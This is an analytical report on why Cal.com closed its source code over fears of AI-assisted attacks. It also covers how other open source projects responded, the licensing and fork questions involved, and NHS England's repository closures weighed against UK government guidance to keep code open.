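At the Vancouver press conference that apenwarr transcribed, Pumfleet partly answered the question about the $100. He said that Cal.com runs six AI vulnerability scanners in parallel and that "they all find different things", which he found frightening. He did not name the scanners or say when the company had started using them. If his description is accurate, Cal.com was putting real effort into finding its own flaws, which would be strange if security were only a pretext.

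In the stage conversation that apenwarr also transcribed, the interviewer asked what had led to the change and whether customers had been asking what was happening to their data. Pumfleet said AI had become better at building and breaking software. He said Cal.com had a duty to protect its customers and had done "a bit of a risk assessment", but he did not say that any customer had asked for closed code. Nobody on stage asked him about revenue, rivals or investors, and he did not say whether they had played a part.

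### Why mixed motives fit best

Both founders gave security as the reason in April and again in May, and Cal.com's recent history makes their fear credible. Business interests clearly influenced what the company kept for itself. Nothing public shows whether they also influenced the decision to close the code, but it would be surprising if a company with investors and paying customers had ignored those interests.

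Saffron's distinction between business decisions and security decisions is also less clear than it sounds. Cal.com has to pay for scanners and for engineers to check the results, and it would lose customers after a serious breach. When Pumfleet told ZDNET that he wanted to run a scheduling company and not a cybersecurity company, he was giving a business reason for a security decision.

Two motives can work together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose publishing the code is worth 10 a year to Cal.com in publicity and outside help, and costs it 6 in lost sales and 2 in extra security work. The company gains 2 by staying open. If AI scanners then raise the security cost from 2 to 5, openness costs 11 and brings in 10, so the company closes its code.

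In this example, Pumfleet could honestly say that AI security was the reason, because nothing else had changed. A critic could reply that lost sales were the larger cost, and that without them the company would have kept its code open despite the scanners. Both would be right. The example also shows why Discourse could face the same AI models and decide differently without either company being dishonest. Discourse may lose fewer sales by publishing its code, or benefit more from people reading it.

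Cal.com's motives do not change how much its source code would help an attacker's AI agent. Even if security was an excuse, the company could be right that closed code is somewhat safer. Pumfleet may also have sincerely believed in the benefit but greatly overestimated it. Saffron's arguments about scanning and outside help do not depend on his guess about Cal.com's motives.

Cal.com's motive matters more for claims that outsiders can't check, such as how much its six scanners disagree and how thoroughly it rewrote its login code. The motive also affects whether Cal.com will return to open source, as it hopes to. Better defensive tools should make it more willing to publish its code if it closed the code mainly out of fear of attackers, but not if the main reason was lost sales.

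## Which software projects refused to follow, and which closed?

Several projects responded to Cal.com within days, and all of them kept their code public. No comparable company seems to have since closed a product and cited AI attacks as the reason. The nearest case is NHS England, a public body that closed many of its repositories a few weeks later.

That finding rests on only two English-language searches for such closures, one of the web and one of the news. They could easily have missed a small company, an announcement in another language, or a firm that made its repository private without announcing it. But people who wrote about the trend months later did not point to other cases either. At the end of October, *The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026) still used Cal.com as the example of a company that had closed its source.

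IT Pro's *Will AI ring the death knell for open source?* lists Cal.com among organizations struggling because of AI, along with Tailwind, curl, Jazzband, Godot and the NHS. The other four had different problems from Cal.com and the NHS. Tailwind, which makes a web design toolkit, cut its development team from four people to one in January. It blamed AI for a fall in visits to its documentation, where people find out about its paid products. Mike McQuaid, who leads the software installer Homebrew, told IT Pro that talk of many projects closing their source or winding down was overstated.

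### Replies and reversals after April

The first replies came from Strix, Vikunja and Discourse. The head of the Thunderbird project also promised, in the Hacker News discussion of the announcement, that its scheduling tool would always be open source. Sarbu's *Xata is now open source* announced a move in the opposite direction from Cal.com's. Corbridge's *Update #47* described a security company having doubts about publishing its code. In the autumn, Saidi's *Closing Up* (2026) gave a developer's reasons for starting to close some of his projects.

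| Date in 2026 | Who | Decision | Main reason given | Named Cal.com? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Strix (AI security testing) | Stayed open | AI agents can attack closed services too | Yes |
| Mid-April | Thunderbird Appointment (scheduling) | Promised to stay open | None | Yes |
| By 16 April | Discourse (forums) | Stayed open | Closure hurts defenders more than attackers | Yes |
| 16 April | Vikunja (to-do lists) | Stayed open | Outsiders report flaws, and closing would be hard | Yes |
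| Mid-April | Xata (databases) | Opened most of its platform | Teams using AI agents need realistic data to test on | In a comment on Hacker News |
| About the end of April | Secure Agentics (AI security) | Reconsidered a planned open release | Anyone could scan the code with AI | Yes |
| 29 October | Daniel Saidi (developer tools) | Closed one project, with more to follow | AI training and little feedback from users | No |

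Most of those who refused had something to gain from responding publicly. Strix sells the kind of testing it recommended, and the head of Thunderbird offered to help people "replace Cal.com". Companies that were happy to stay open got easy publicity by saying so, and those with doubts had good reason to keep quiet, so the list is a poor guide to what software companies in general thought.

Xata, which runs databases for customers, announced its decision to publish its code at about the same time as Cal.com's announcement, but the timing was a coincidence. Someone from Xata wrote on Hacker News that the company had considered arguments both ways. Publishing the code makes the product easier to copy, but the commenter expected open projects to get more scrutiny sooner, so that bugs would not linger. Like Cal.com, Xata ended up with a mix of public and private code, keeping private its own storage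 engine and the code for running many customers' installations across regions, among other parts.

Corbridge's company had planned to publish the source code of its first product. He had used open-source tools throughout his career, sometimes for clients who needed to know what every line of code did. After Cal.com's announcement, the company discussed whether to publish everything anyway, scan the code thoroughly first, or publish a smaller edition without the parts that handle customer data. He was still undecided when he wrote. Cal.com may have influenced decisions like this more than it influenced projects whose code was already public, but lists of closures don't include companies that quietly drop plans to publish.

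Like Cal.com, Saidi closed a project, but for reasons unrelated to security. He maintained more than 20 open source projects and found that fewer people were reporting problems, proposing changes or giving feedback. He also disliked the thought that his code, documentation and design decisions would train AI models to help others build the same thing without him. He archived the public version of OnboardingKit, which stays under the MIT licence but gets no more updates, and started a closed version with free and paid licences. He expected to sell few paid licences.

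### Vikunja's four reasons

Whenever a project like Cal.com closes, users ask whether Vikunja could do the same. Vikunja's maintainer responded on 16 April with a post about what would have to change before Vikunja could close. The maintainer didn't want to reply with a promise to stay open, because every founder who later closed a project had made one and had probably meant it.

In the post, the maintainer first disputed Cal.com's security argument on much the same grounds as Saffron, and added that Project Glasswing could help open projects only because their source code was available to search. The maintainer was fairly generous to companies that change their licences. Large cloud companies had sold database makers' software as a service and contributed little in return, and the maintainer thinks nobody has solved that problem cleanly.

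The post then gives four reasons why Vikunja would be hard to close, starting with its licence, the AGPL. The maintainer wrote that anyone who ran a closed version of Vikunja as a service would violate the terms of every contributor whose code was in it. But Cal.com's core was under the AGPL too, and an owner who holds all the rights can close AGPL code. Some companies even make money by selling exceptions to the licence. Forster's *Open Source in the AI Era, why Risk Transfer Became the Product*, written before Cal.com's announcement, describes how the login software company Zitadel offers its code under the AGPL and sells commercial agreements to organizations that would rather pay than share their changes.

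The second reason is the strongest, because the AGPL restricts a project's owner only if other people own part of the code. Vikunja has no contributor license agreement (CLA), so the maintainer may use outsiders' code only on the AGPL's terms. To close the project, the maintainer would need permission from everyone who has written a substantial patch, or would have to rewrite all their contributions. Users can check this in the repository, where no proposed change comes with an agreement to sign. In a Hacker News thread about *Cal.diy*, one commenter recommended the same arrangement to any project that wants to reassure its users.

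According to Vikunja's maintainer, MongoDB, HashiCorp and Redis all had CLAs before they changed their licences. Redis is a doubtful example because it had used the BSD licence, which, like MIT, allows people to put the code into closed products. The company therefore didn't need a CLA to release later versions under stricter terms. Not having a CLA protects users only if the project also uses a licence like the AGPL.

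It is unclear whether Cal.com had a contributor license agreement (CLA). Corbridge writes that the product had nearly 1,000 contributors. In April, the company moved the code it left public from the AGPL to MIT. Contributions from the project's early MIT period did not prevent this. For later ones, a company would normally need either the contributors' permission or an agreement that gave it wider rights, so it seems likely that Cal.com had such an agreement.

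It is also unclear whether Discourse has one, but that matters less in its case. Because GPLv2 lacks the AGPL's rule about online services, Discourse could probably keep its new server code private even if outsiders own part of the code, as long as it ran that code only on its own machines. The code that visitors' browsers download might be different, because Discourse sends them copies. Saffron's promise to stay open therefore depends more on the founders' intentions than Vikunja's does.

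AI may also weaken Vikunja's second safeguard. Vikunja's maintainer called rewriting everyone's contributions impractical, but Bleasel describes a similar rewrite in March. The maintainer of chardet, a library that detects how a text file encodes its characters, rewrote it with Claude and moved it from the LGPL, a relative of the AGPL, to MIT. Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original, objected that this was not a clean-room rewrite. Richard Fontana, an open source lawyer, saw no basis for keeping the old licence, and Heather Meeker thought he was probably right. No court has ruled on this. If the courts agree with Fontana, a maintainer may be able to rewrite a project with an AI agent in a few weeks and close it without the contributors' consent.

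Vikunja's third reason is that it has no investors. The maintainer says licence changes usually happen when investors want to sell their stake, so the company has to earn more and tries to get the money from people who host the software themselves. Vikunja answers only to its contributors and paying customers, and the maintainer promised to publish any paid tier in the same repository under the same licence. Having no investors removes one kind of pressure, but it would be the easiest of the four conditions to change, because the maintainer could accept an investment without asking contributors. Saidi's case also shows that a developer can lose interest in open source without pressure from investors.

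The last reason is that anyone has the right to fork the code. Cal.com's users had the same right under the AGPL, and it did not stop the company from closing its source. Users can move to a fork after a project closes, but only if someone is willing to create and maintain one.

Vikunja's maintainer conceded that "None of this is a guarantee", but argued that undoing these safeguards would be visible and contested. That seems right, since contributors would notice if, for example, Vikunja started asking them to sign a CLA. But if the maintainer ignored their rights, a contributor would still have to object, and probably pay a lawyer.

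### What earlier forks achieved

Vikunja's maintainer cites four companies that changed their licences before Cal.com closed its code: MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis. MongoDB and Elastic adopted the Server Side Public License (SSPL), which requires a company that sells the software as a service to publish the source code of the other programs it uses to run that service. HashiCorp chose the Business Source License (BSL), which lets people read the code but limits competing commercial use.

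| Software | Licence change | Fork | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | SSPL, 2018 | None mentioned | Still under the SSPL |
| Elasticsearch | SSPL, 2021 | OpenSearch, 2021 | Elastic added the AGPL as an option in 2024 |
| Terraform | BSL, August 2023 | OpenTofu, 2023 | Still under the BSL, after IBM bought its maker, HashiCorp |
| Redis | SSPL, March 2024 | Valkey, 2024 | Redis returned to the AGPL in 2025 |

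Two of the four companies returned to open source. The maintainer gives the forks much of the credit, because Valkey took over a large part of Redis's business use and OpenSearch grew quickly. The order of events fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Terraform also had a successful fork, OpenTofu. The maintainer says a large share of Terraform's users have moved to it or are considering it, but HashiCorp has not changed the licence back.

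These forks also had corporate funding that a fork of Vikunja or Cal.com might lack. Amazon started OpenSearch, and most cloud companies now offer Valkey as their default. These companies earn money from hosting databases and can afford to pay engineers to maintain them. To-do list and booking software doesn't have such wealthy users, so a fork would probably depend on volunteers.

The four companies also left their new code readable because they were worried about rival hosts, not attackers. Developers of a fork could therefore see when the original company fixed a flaw and check whether their fork had it too. Anyone who forks Cal.com has to find new flaws without seeing the company's fixes.

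### Cal.diy since the split

No community fork on the scale of Valkey or OpenTofu seems to have appeared since Cal.com's announcement. About a week after it, a commenter in the *Cal.diy* thread asked why there wasn't one and guessed that few people had been using the open version. A week was too early to judge, and there are other explanations. Cal.com had supplied a free edition itself, and another commenter suspected that the company wanted to get ahead of anyone planning a fork. A third thought that people care less about proven reliability in a scheduling tool than in a database, and would rather have an AI model write a new scheduling tool.

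The first commenter also pointed out that the repository's history still contains the full product, and thought nothing in the licence prevented people from using it. This is true of the AGPL code, but the enterprise folder was under a commercial licence, so anyone who wants those features in a free fork has to rewrite them. One user was tempted to do so and looked for a domain name. The cheapest candidate, cal.ws, cost $630, more than the user expected to pay for AI to write the code.

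Most of Cal.diy's stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its repository, were originally given to Cal.com. Users star a repository roughly as a bookmark or a sign of approval. Cal.com renamed its old repository instead of starting a new one, so Cal.diy inherited five years of stars. The index ecosyste.ms recorded 41,161 stars on 15 April, the day after the announcement. By autumn the total was 50,009, according to OpenAlternative's listing *Cal.com*. At most about 8,800 people can have starred Cal.diy itself, and some of them may have been looking for Cal.com.

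OpenAlternative also shows that someone had changed the code within the previous hour, so the maintainers had not abandoned the project, though the change could have been anything from a security fix to a corrected translation. It lists Cal.diy's current version as 6.2.0, while Holguin reported that Cal.com had reached 6.4 in April. Cal.diy may have fallen behind, or the two products may just number their releases separately now. Version 6.2.0 is later than the releases that fixed the account takeover flaws of January, so it should include those fixes. The version numbers don't show how quickly the maintainers fix newly found flaws, which matters more to anyone who relies on Cal.diy.

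Cal.com did little to encourage self-hosters. One quoted an email from the company saying it would stop providing public Docker images, ready-made packages that make a program much easier to install, and that the recipient's team would have to build its own. The email added, "Please do not use Cal.diy — it's not intended for enterprise use." Another self-hoster relied on the Docker image and had team features in an existing installation. This person expected to lose both and considered building a replacement over the weekend.

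Outside developers had mixed feelings. On Hacker News, a former contributor remembered the project fondly and wished the company luck, saying it had offered access to a kind of codebase that was hard to find in their part of the world. Others felt that Cal.com had used free contributions to attract customers and then dropped the contributors.

### Rebuilding instead of forking

Some developers were already worried that AI could copy their software before Cal.com raised concerns about AI-made attacks. In February, tldraw, which makes drawing software, proposed moving its tests into a private repository. Good tests describe in detail how a program should behave, so an AI agent could use them to rebuild the program without copying its code. The proposal was a response to competition and would not have hidden tldraw's main code. According to Bleasel, Steve Ruiz of tldraw later said that it was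 mostly a joke, and tldraw never moved the tests.

The fear behind the joke was reasonable. Bleasel writes that in October a developer's agents translated the TypeScript compiler from Go into Rust, and the result passed nearly all of the official tests. An employee of the database company Neon rebuilt its customer console in about half a day for roughly $100. A licence gives little protection against such rewrites because it covers a program's code, not its behaviour.

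The same tools help people who want to leave Cal.com. In the *Cal.diy* thread, one user had just installed calrs, a new AGPL scheduling tool, and was delighted with it. Others noted that AI had written most of the code. It comes from people at Vates, a company that maintains and runs open source server software, so calrs may last longer than most weekend projects. Tymeslot is another AGPL alternative. Digital Escape Tools' *Tymeslot* lists calendar connections, automatic video rooms and paid bookings among its features, all free and unlimited for people who host it themselves. NeetoCal's chief executive also recommended his own product in the thread, while admitting that it was closed source. Neither the thread nor the listing shows how many people moved.

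Someone who leaves Cal.com over its handling of security may be taking a bigger risk by moving to a tool that is only a few months old. After Cloudflare used AI to rebuild the web framework Next.js as vinext, Next.js's developer, Vercel, reported seven vulnerabilities in vinext within a week and the security firm Hacktron found 24, according to Bleasel. One of them leaked users' sessions from one request to another.

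### Open code, fewer contributions

Many projects that kept their code public became much stricter in 2026 about what outsiders could send them. This has different effects from Cal.com's decision, because a project that refuses all outside patches can still let everyone read its code, fork it and report flaws privately.

Projects that limited outside contributions usually did so because of the work of reviewing them. AI can write a plausible change in seconds, but a maintainer then has to understand it and check it for errors. As GitHub put it in February, "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not." *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) describes the controls GitHub gave maintainers. By February they could reserve pull requests (proposed changes to the code) for approved collaborators or turn them off altogether. From 17 June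 they could limit how many each outsider had open at once. On 29 June GitHub let them restrict issues, the threads where people report problems, in the same way. Chiang found the restrictions on issues more troubling, because issues are the main way people who don't write code tell a project what is wrong.

Complete bans on AI-written contributions are still unusual. On 20 November, the site Open Source Says No was tracking the policies of 221 large or important projects, and only 24 had a complete ban. Most of the others accepted AI-assisted work on conditions such as disclosure or human review.

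Projects limited AI contributions in different ways. PC Gamer reported that the game engine Godot decided to forbid AI-authored code and pull requests from AI agents, to reduce the burden on maintainers and leave them time to train newcomers. ESLint, which checks JavaScript code for mistakes, considers AI-generated changes only for problems that its team has already agreed to address, and does not pay for work done mainly by AI. Gooding (2026) reported in *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration* that ESLint also ended its paid contributor programme in November. Homebrew did not need a ban, as McQuaid told IT Pro that its bots close low-effort submissions automatically and that maintainers don't bother to reply.

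Jazzband, a group that jointly maintained Python packages, could not solve its problems with stricter rules and shut down after ten years. It had let anyone join and let every member change its code directly, which became unworkable when AI-generated spam arrived.

Curl had also ended its bounty for finding security flaws, and in October Google paused the one for its open source software. Kelly (2026), in *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions*, quotes Google's explanation that the vast majority of the automated submissions were not valid.

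Chiang argues that limits on contributions from strangers save maintainers' time but do little for security. The malicious code in the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, two well-known attacks on open source software, was published from accounts the projects already trusted. Curl leaves pull requests open to everyone because nobody has to look at one until it passes about 200 automatic checks.

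Refusing outside code can also make a later closure easier. Vikunja's maintainer cannot relicense the project alone because so many other people own parts of the code. A new project that never accepts outside patches has a single owner, who can close it without anyone else's consent.

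## Did public bodies hide their code too?

NHS England, which runs the health service in England, ordered its staff to hide most of its public code. HSJ (2026), a magazine for health service managers, dates the order to 29 April 2026, 15 days after Cal.com's announcement. This is the largest known closure for reasons like Cal.com's. Two weeks later, the central government's digital specialists advised the whole public sector to keep publishing its code.

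### The order of 29 April

The order was an internal guidance note called SDLC-8. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* quotes its main rule that, from 11 May, "all source code repositories must be private by default". A team that wanted to keep a repository public had to show an "explicit and exceptional need" and get approval from NHS England's Engineering Board. Teams had one week, until the end of 6 May, to ask for an exemption.

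NHS England wrote in the note that public repositories could reveal source code, design decisions and details of how its systems are configured. It said the risk had grown now that AI models such as Mythos can take in and reason about large amounts of code. This is close to Pumfleet's argument about blueprints, but NHS England was also worried about what the code reveals about the organisation around it. Even without finding a bug, an attacker might learn which systems connect to each other.

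The order reversed a long-standing policy. The NHS service manual tells teams to publish new code because "public services are built with public money", according to *NHS to close-source hundreds of GitHub repos over AI, security concerns* (Jones, 2026), an article on the technology site The Register. Other teams can then reuse the code, and the NHS is less likely to depend on one supplier. When NHS England closes a repository, other public bodies may have to pay for software that already exists.

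A spokesperson told both publications that the restriction was temporary, "while we assess the impact of rapid developments in AI models". NHS England did not tell The Register when the restriction would end or which threats to its repositories it considered most serious.

### The warning from researchers with Mythos

According to HSJ, the order followed a warning from the Software Stewardship Lab, a non-profit that works to protect open source technology. The lab had early access to Mythos Preview and used it to find "pretty severe" vulnerabilities. Its executive director, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, alerted NHS England and told HSJ that attackers who exploited the flaws could seriously affect services the public uses.

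So NHS England had a more specific reason for alarm than the OpenBSD bug Pumfleet cited, but it is unclear whose code contained the flaws. HSJ refers both to open source software used across the NHS and to the NHS's own open source software, and Harbuz said the problems were "not unique to the NHS". If the flaws were in a shared library, closing NHS England's repositories would not hide them, because the library would still be public. Closing them would at most make it harder to see which NHS services used the library.

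Harbuz himself said that restricting access "will not improve security". His opinion matters more than most because he knew what the flaws were. But he leads an organisation devoted to open source, so he was always likely to prefer another remedy.

None of the published accounts shows that Cal.com influenced NHS England. The two organisations gave similar reasons within about two weeks of each other, but both were reacting to the same new models, and HSJ's account explains NHS England's order without any influence from Cal.com. Someone at NHS England may have read Pumfleet's post, but there is no evidence that anyone did.

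NHS England also seemed to be losing interest in open source before Mythos Preview appeared. In December 2025 it removed the open source policy pages from its websites without an announcement, as Digital Health News' *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages* (2025) reported. A spokesperson called this a routine clean-up and said the policies had lapsed in 2021, when NHSX, a former NHS technology unit, merged into other bodies. But a source working with NHS England said the organisation had removed the policies because of security concerns and because it did not think it had the capacity to maintain open source software.

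One anonymous source contradicts the official explanation, which may well be true. If the source was right, Mythos gave NHS England a reason to do what it was already inclined to do. Some critics suspected the same of Cal.com. A shortage of staff would be a poor reason to hide code, since someone has to maintain the service whether or not its code is public.

### Support for caution, and the objections

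Digital Health News reported that security experts supported caution. It quoted Saif Abed, who runs a health care cyber security consultancy, calling the order "a sensible temporary step". Abed also expected NHS England to publish an assessment of the threat from systems such as Mythos and to fund a plan for dealing with it. By September, four months into the order, NHS England had not published that assessment. Kimmich and John wrote that month that NHS England had closed the code without publishing a threat model.

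The best-known opponent was Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at NHSX who had helped write the policies that NHS England was now abandoning. He thought the order was an overreaction by non-technical managers who had received an alarming briefing. He argued that most of the repositories held material such as data sets, guidance and internal tools, which could not realistically lead to a security incident. NHS sources told The Register much the same, mentioning documentation, architecture diagrams and web apps for managing clinic times.

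Most of that is probably harmless, though an architecture diagram can help an intruder who is already inside a network decide where to go next. Eden also pointed to the Covid contact-tracing app, whose code the NHS published during the pandemic. Millions of people installed the app and hostile states had good reason to study it, but he says publishing the code caused no security incidents. That was before AI scanning, however, as were most of Discourse's 13 years without trouble.

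The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a charity that campaigns for software people may freely use and share, objected on 4 May. *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (FSFE, 2026) made largely the same arguments that Saffron had made against Cal.com. An open letter asking NHS England to keep its code open had 74 signatures when Digital Health News reported on it. Kimmich and John mention a petition, probably the same text, that passed 2,000 signatures within days.

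### How many repositories disappeared

Nobody has published a definite count of the repositories NHS England closed in May. Kimmich and John found that reports as of 17 May put the number between nearly 200 and over 850, and that many NHS repositories were still public.

They do not explain the gap, but it could have several causes. The NHS keeps its code in more than one GitHub organisation (a shared account that groups repositories), so the total depends on which organisations a count includes. Teams were still closing repositories that month, and some reports may have counted those due to close as well as those already closed. A repository can also disappear from its public address for ordinary reasons, such as a team moving or deleting it.

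Volunteers had copied much of the code before it was taken down. One of them, known as Jonty, keeps a list and copies of repositories that British public bodies have removed. Jenny List looked through the archive for the electronics site Hackaday in *The Code The British Government Doesn’t Want You To See (Any More)* (2026). She found web pages, scripts for government statistics and odd pieces of server code, which she called "flotsam and jetsam". The archive also includes climate code from the Met Office, the national weather service, so not all the closures it records were prompted by AI.

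An attacker can therefore still get much of the code as it stood in May. As with Cal.com, closing the code mainly protects what the teams have written since.

### The Government Digital Service's guidance

On 14 May the Government Digital Service (GDS), which sets digital standards for the British government, published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. It did so after technology leaders in the civil service raised concerns, according to The Stack's *UK gov tells public sector to keep publishing code*. GDS mentioned recent reports of organisations restricting their repositories because of AI, and warned that leaders may reach for "blanket closure in response to uncertainty". It did not name NHS England or Cal.com.

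GDS made four recommendations:

1. Meet a minimum standard of security for every system that the public can reach.
2. Keep code open by default.
3. Give explicit reasons for any exception, and review them periodically.
4. Fix flaws faster, whether the code is open or closed.

Under the minimum standard, every repository needs a named owner, a maintenance plan, and a monitored address where outsiders can report flaws. Teams must keep passwords, keys and sensitive operational details out of the repository, and show that they designed the system securely. They also need automatic scanning and updates, and must set deadlines for fixing serious flaws and be able to prove they meet them. Teams should archive and clearly label code that nobody maintains.

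GDS insisted that a team may not use its inability to meet this standard as a reason to make its code private. It said the team's leaders should either find the staff to run the system safely or retire it. At least in principle, this answers the capacity argument that Digital Health News' source reported in December. The advice may be harder to follow in a health service, because a hospital or clinic can't always do without a system while somebody looks for the money to maintain it. Hiding the code takes minutes and costs almost nothing, which is probably part of its appeal.

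The guidance is less one-sided than some of its admirers suggested. GDS accepted that publishing source code can "modestly reduce attacker uncertainty and speed up analysis", especially where teams are slow to fix flaws, and that AI may increase the effect. But it thought this advantage to attackers usually matters much less than whether flaws exist and how quickly teams fix them.

GDS gave no measurement to support the word "modestly". The advantage Yang and colleagues later measured is arguably more than modest, but it is much closer to GDS's view than to the figure Cal.com repeated.

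GDS also warned that closure can become "a one-way door". Once nobody outside reads the code, teams in different departments develop it in different directions, and preparing it for publication again takes more and more work. Pumfleet, who hopes to return to open source, faces a similar difficulty.

### The exception test, applied to Cal.com

A team that meets the minimum standard may still keep code closed if publishing it would create a specific and believable route to harm. The team has to describe that route in a short threat model, along with the attacker and what publication would add to the attacker's abilities. The exception should cover as little code as possible and expire unless someone approves it again. NHS England, by contrast, had required its teams to justify publishing code.

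The guidance does not bind private companies, and Cal.com has no duty to share its work with other public bodies. But any owner who closes code for security reasons should be able to answer the same three questions. Cal.com has not published its risk assessment, so these answers rest on what is publicly known:

| Question | Possible answer for Cal.com |
|---|---|
| Who is the attacker? | A criminal with an AI agent and a free Cal.com account, looking for customers' personal details or control of their accounts |
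| What would publication add? | The current server code, including every change since the closure, and with it a success rate perhaps 1.6 times as high |
| What is the path to harm? | The agent notices a missing permission check, and the criminal uses it to read other people's bookings or take over an account |

Harm could realistically happen this way, because Gecko Security had found flaws of this kind in Cal.com's product and reported them in January. Cal.com could therefore reasonably argue for hiding the code that handles logins and permissions.

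Cal.com would have more trouble meeting the limits on an exception, because it hid all new work on its commercial product, even the charts of booking statistics, and set no date for reviewing the decision. It might also have had to patch known flaws first, since some of those Strix had reported were still unfixed.

A closure that passed the test might cover only the login and permission code, for six months, while Cal.com worked through its scanners' findings. This would be hard to do because Cal.com has one large product whose parts depend on each other, whereas a government department can close one of its many separate repositories without affecting the others. Outsiders could not run or properly test a version of Cal.com without the login code, so the company would lose much of the help that publishing the rest was supposed to bring.

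### What AI scans found in government code

While NHS England was closing repositories, another part of government was scanning public ones. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the science and technology ministry and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), held weekly sessions in which teams from nine organisations used AI models to search their public code. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, its June account of the trial, reports 407 findings in a month for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. The most serious would have let attackers get around a login, see private data or run their own code. The teams fixed all the critical flaws and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

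The price doesn't include the time of staff, who did much of the work. In one team, six AI agents examined each suspected flaw one after another, challenging the previous agent's conclusions, and then a person checked every line. Some of the 407 were already known, and other safeguards protected against them.

In the trial, departments could give public code to an AI company's model with very little extra review, because they had already checked that it was safe to publish. Neither Pumfleet nor Saffron had mentioned this advantage. A department with private code must first decide whether it may show that code to an outside company. The centre started with public code and planned to include closed code in the second phase, so the obstacle is not permanent.

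Closing the repository would, however, have blocked attacks on one of the flaws. This flaw was in the automation around a repository for an important government service, and a stranger could have exploited it by leaving a specially written comment on a proposed change, which strangers cannot do on a private repository. Repairing the automation also blocked the attack and left the code available.

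More worrying evidence came in November. Kobie (2026) reported in *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* that the security company ControlPlane had used Claude models to scan 349 public codebases from 33 public bodies and found problems in two thirds of them. The Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals, had left working login credentials in a repository for 18 months. Anyone who found them could have opened the Inspectorate's document sites on Microsoft SharePoint.

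This is a stronger argument for caution than a hidden programming error, because someone who finds a password in public code doesn't need an AI model to use it. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the Inspectorate had published the key along with the method. GDS's minimum standard bans publishing secrets, but the case shows that the ban alone does not prevent it. The organisation had to cancel the credentials, because anybody might have copied them in the previous 18 months and making the repository private on the day of the discovery would not have been enough.

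NHS England could reasonably cite ControlPlane's results to support checking every repository before leaving it public. The results do not show that code should stay hidden after it passes the check, and they include no comparison with private code, where careless teams also leave passwords. The same is true of the results of Project Dromos, in which AI testing found more than 1,300 security flaws across 18 departments (Chapman, 2026, *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*). The government did announce new investment, and the total is a good reason to spend more on repairs, but it provides little evidence about the effect of publishing code.

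### Still closed in November

NHS England has not reversed its order. *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026), written for the FSFE on 23 November, reported that the closures had continued. At least 152 more repositories from four NHS-related GitHub organisations had disappeared from their public addresses since the beginning of September. About a third of those organisations' repositories had disappeared since May. The missing repositories include code for vaccination and screening services, standards that let health systems exchange data, and the calculations behind official health statistics.

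The FSFE campaigns against such closures, and its figure of 152 comes from Jonty's list, which may include repositories that a team moved or retired for other reasons. Even so, the trend is clear enough to make "temporarily" look doubtful. Security aside, hiding the calculations also means researchers can no longer check how the NHS arrived at its statistics.

Eden had filed a freedom of information request for the internal discussions that led to the order. The request was still pending when Kimmich and John wrote in September, although public bodies normally have 20 working days to reply. No answer seems to have become public since. The documents might show how serious the Mythos findings were, whether anyone considered the drawbacks of closing the code, and perhaps whether anyone mentioned Cal.com.

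GDS has not been able to make NHS England change course. Kimmich and John explain that NHS England has considerable independence from the central government on digital matters, and that GDS enforces its standards inconsistently. They compare this with the United States, where the government stopped requiring its software suppliers to declare that they followed secure development practices in January 2026. Kimmich and John conclude that good rules do not last unless an authority is willing to enforce them.

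Elsewhere in the British government, at least one ministry has continued to publish code. In September the housing ministry released the source code of the system it uses to manage data for Homes for Ukraine, a scheme in which British households host Ukrainian refugees. Stevens (2026), the system's lead developer, admitted in *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data’s code to open source* that working in public can be "daunting" because everyone can see the mistakes. The ministry still allows teams to keep some code private for security reasons, which is roughly what GDS recommends.

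Kimmich and John feared that officials in the European Union, Australia, Canada and the United States would hear similar briefings and copy NHS England, but they named no government that had done so. The advice they describe mostly favours using AI for defence. In July the European Commission encouraged organisations to use AI to find and fix their flaws sooner, and promised a secure testing platform for critical sectors, including health. In *Frontier AI*, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre recommends reviewing ordinary security controls and advises on scanning one's own code with AI safely.
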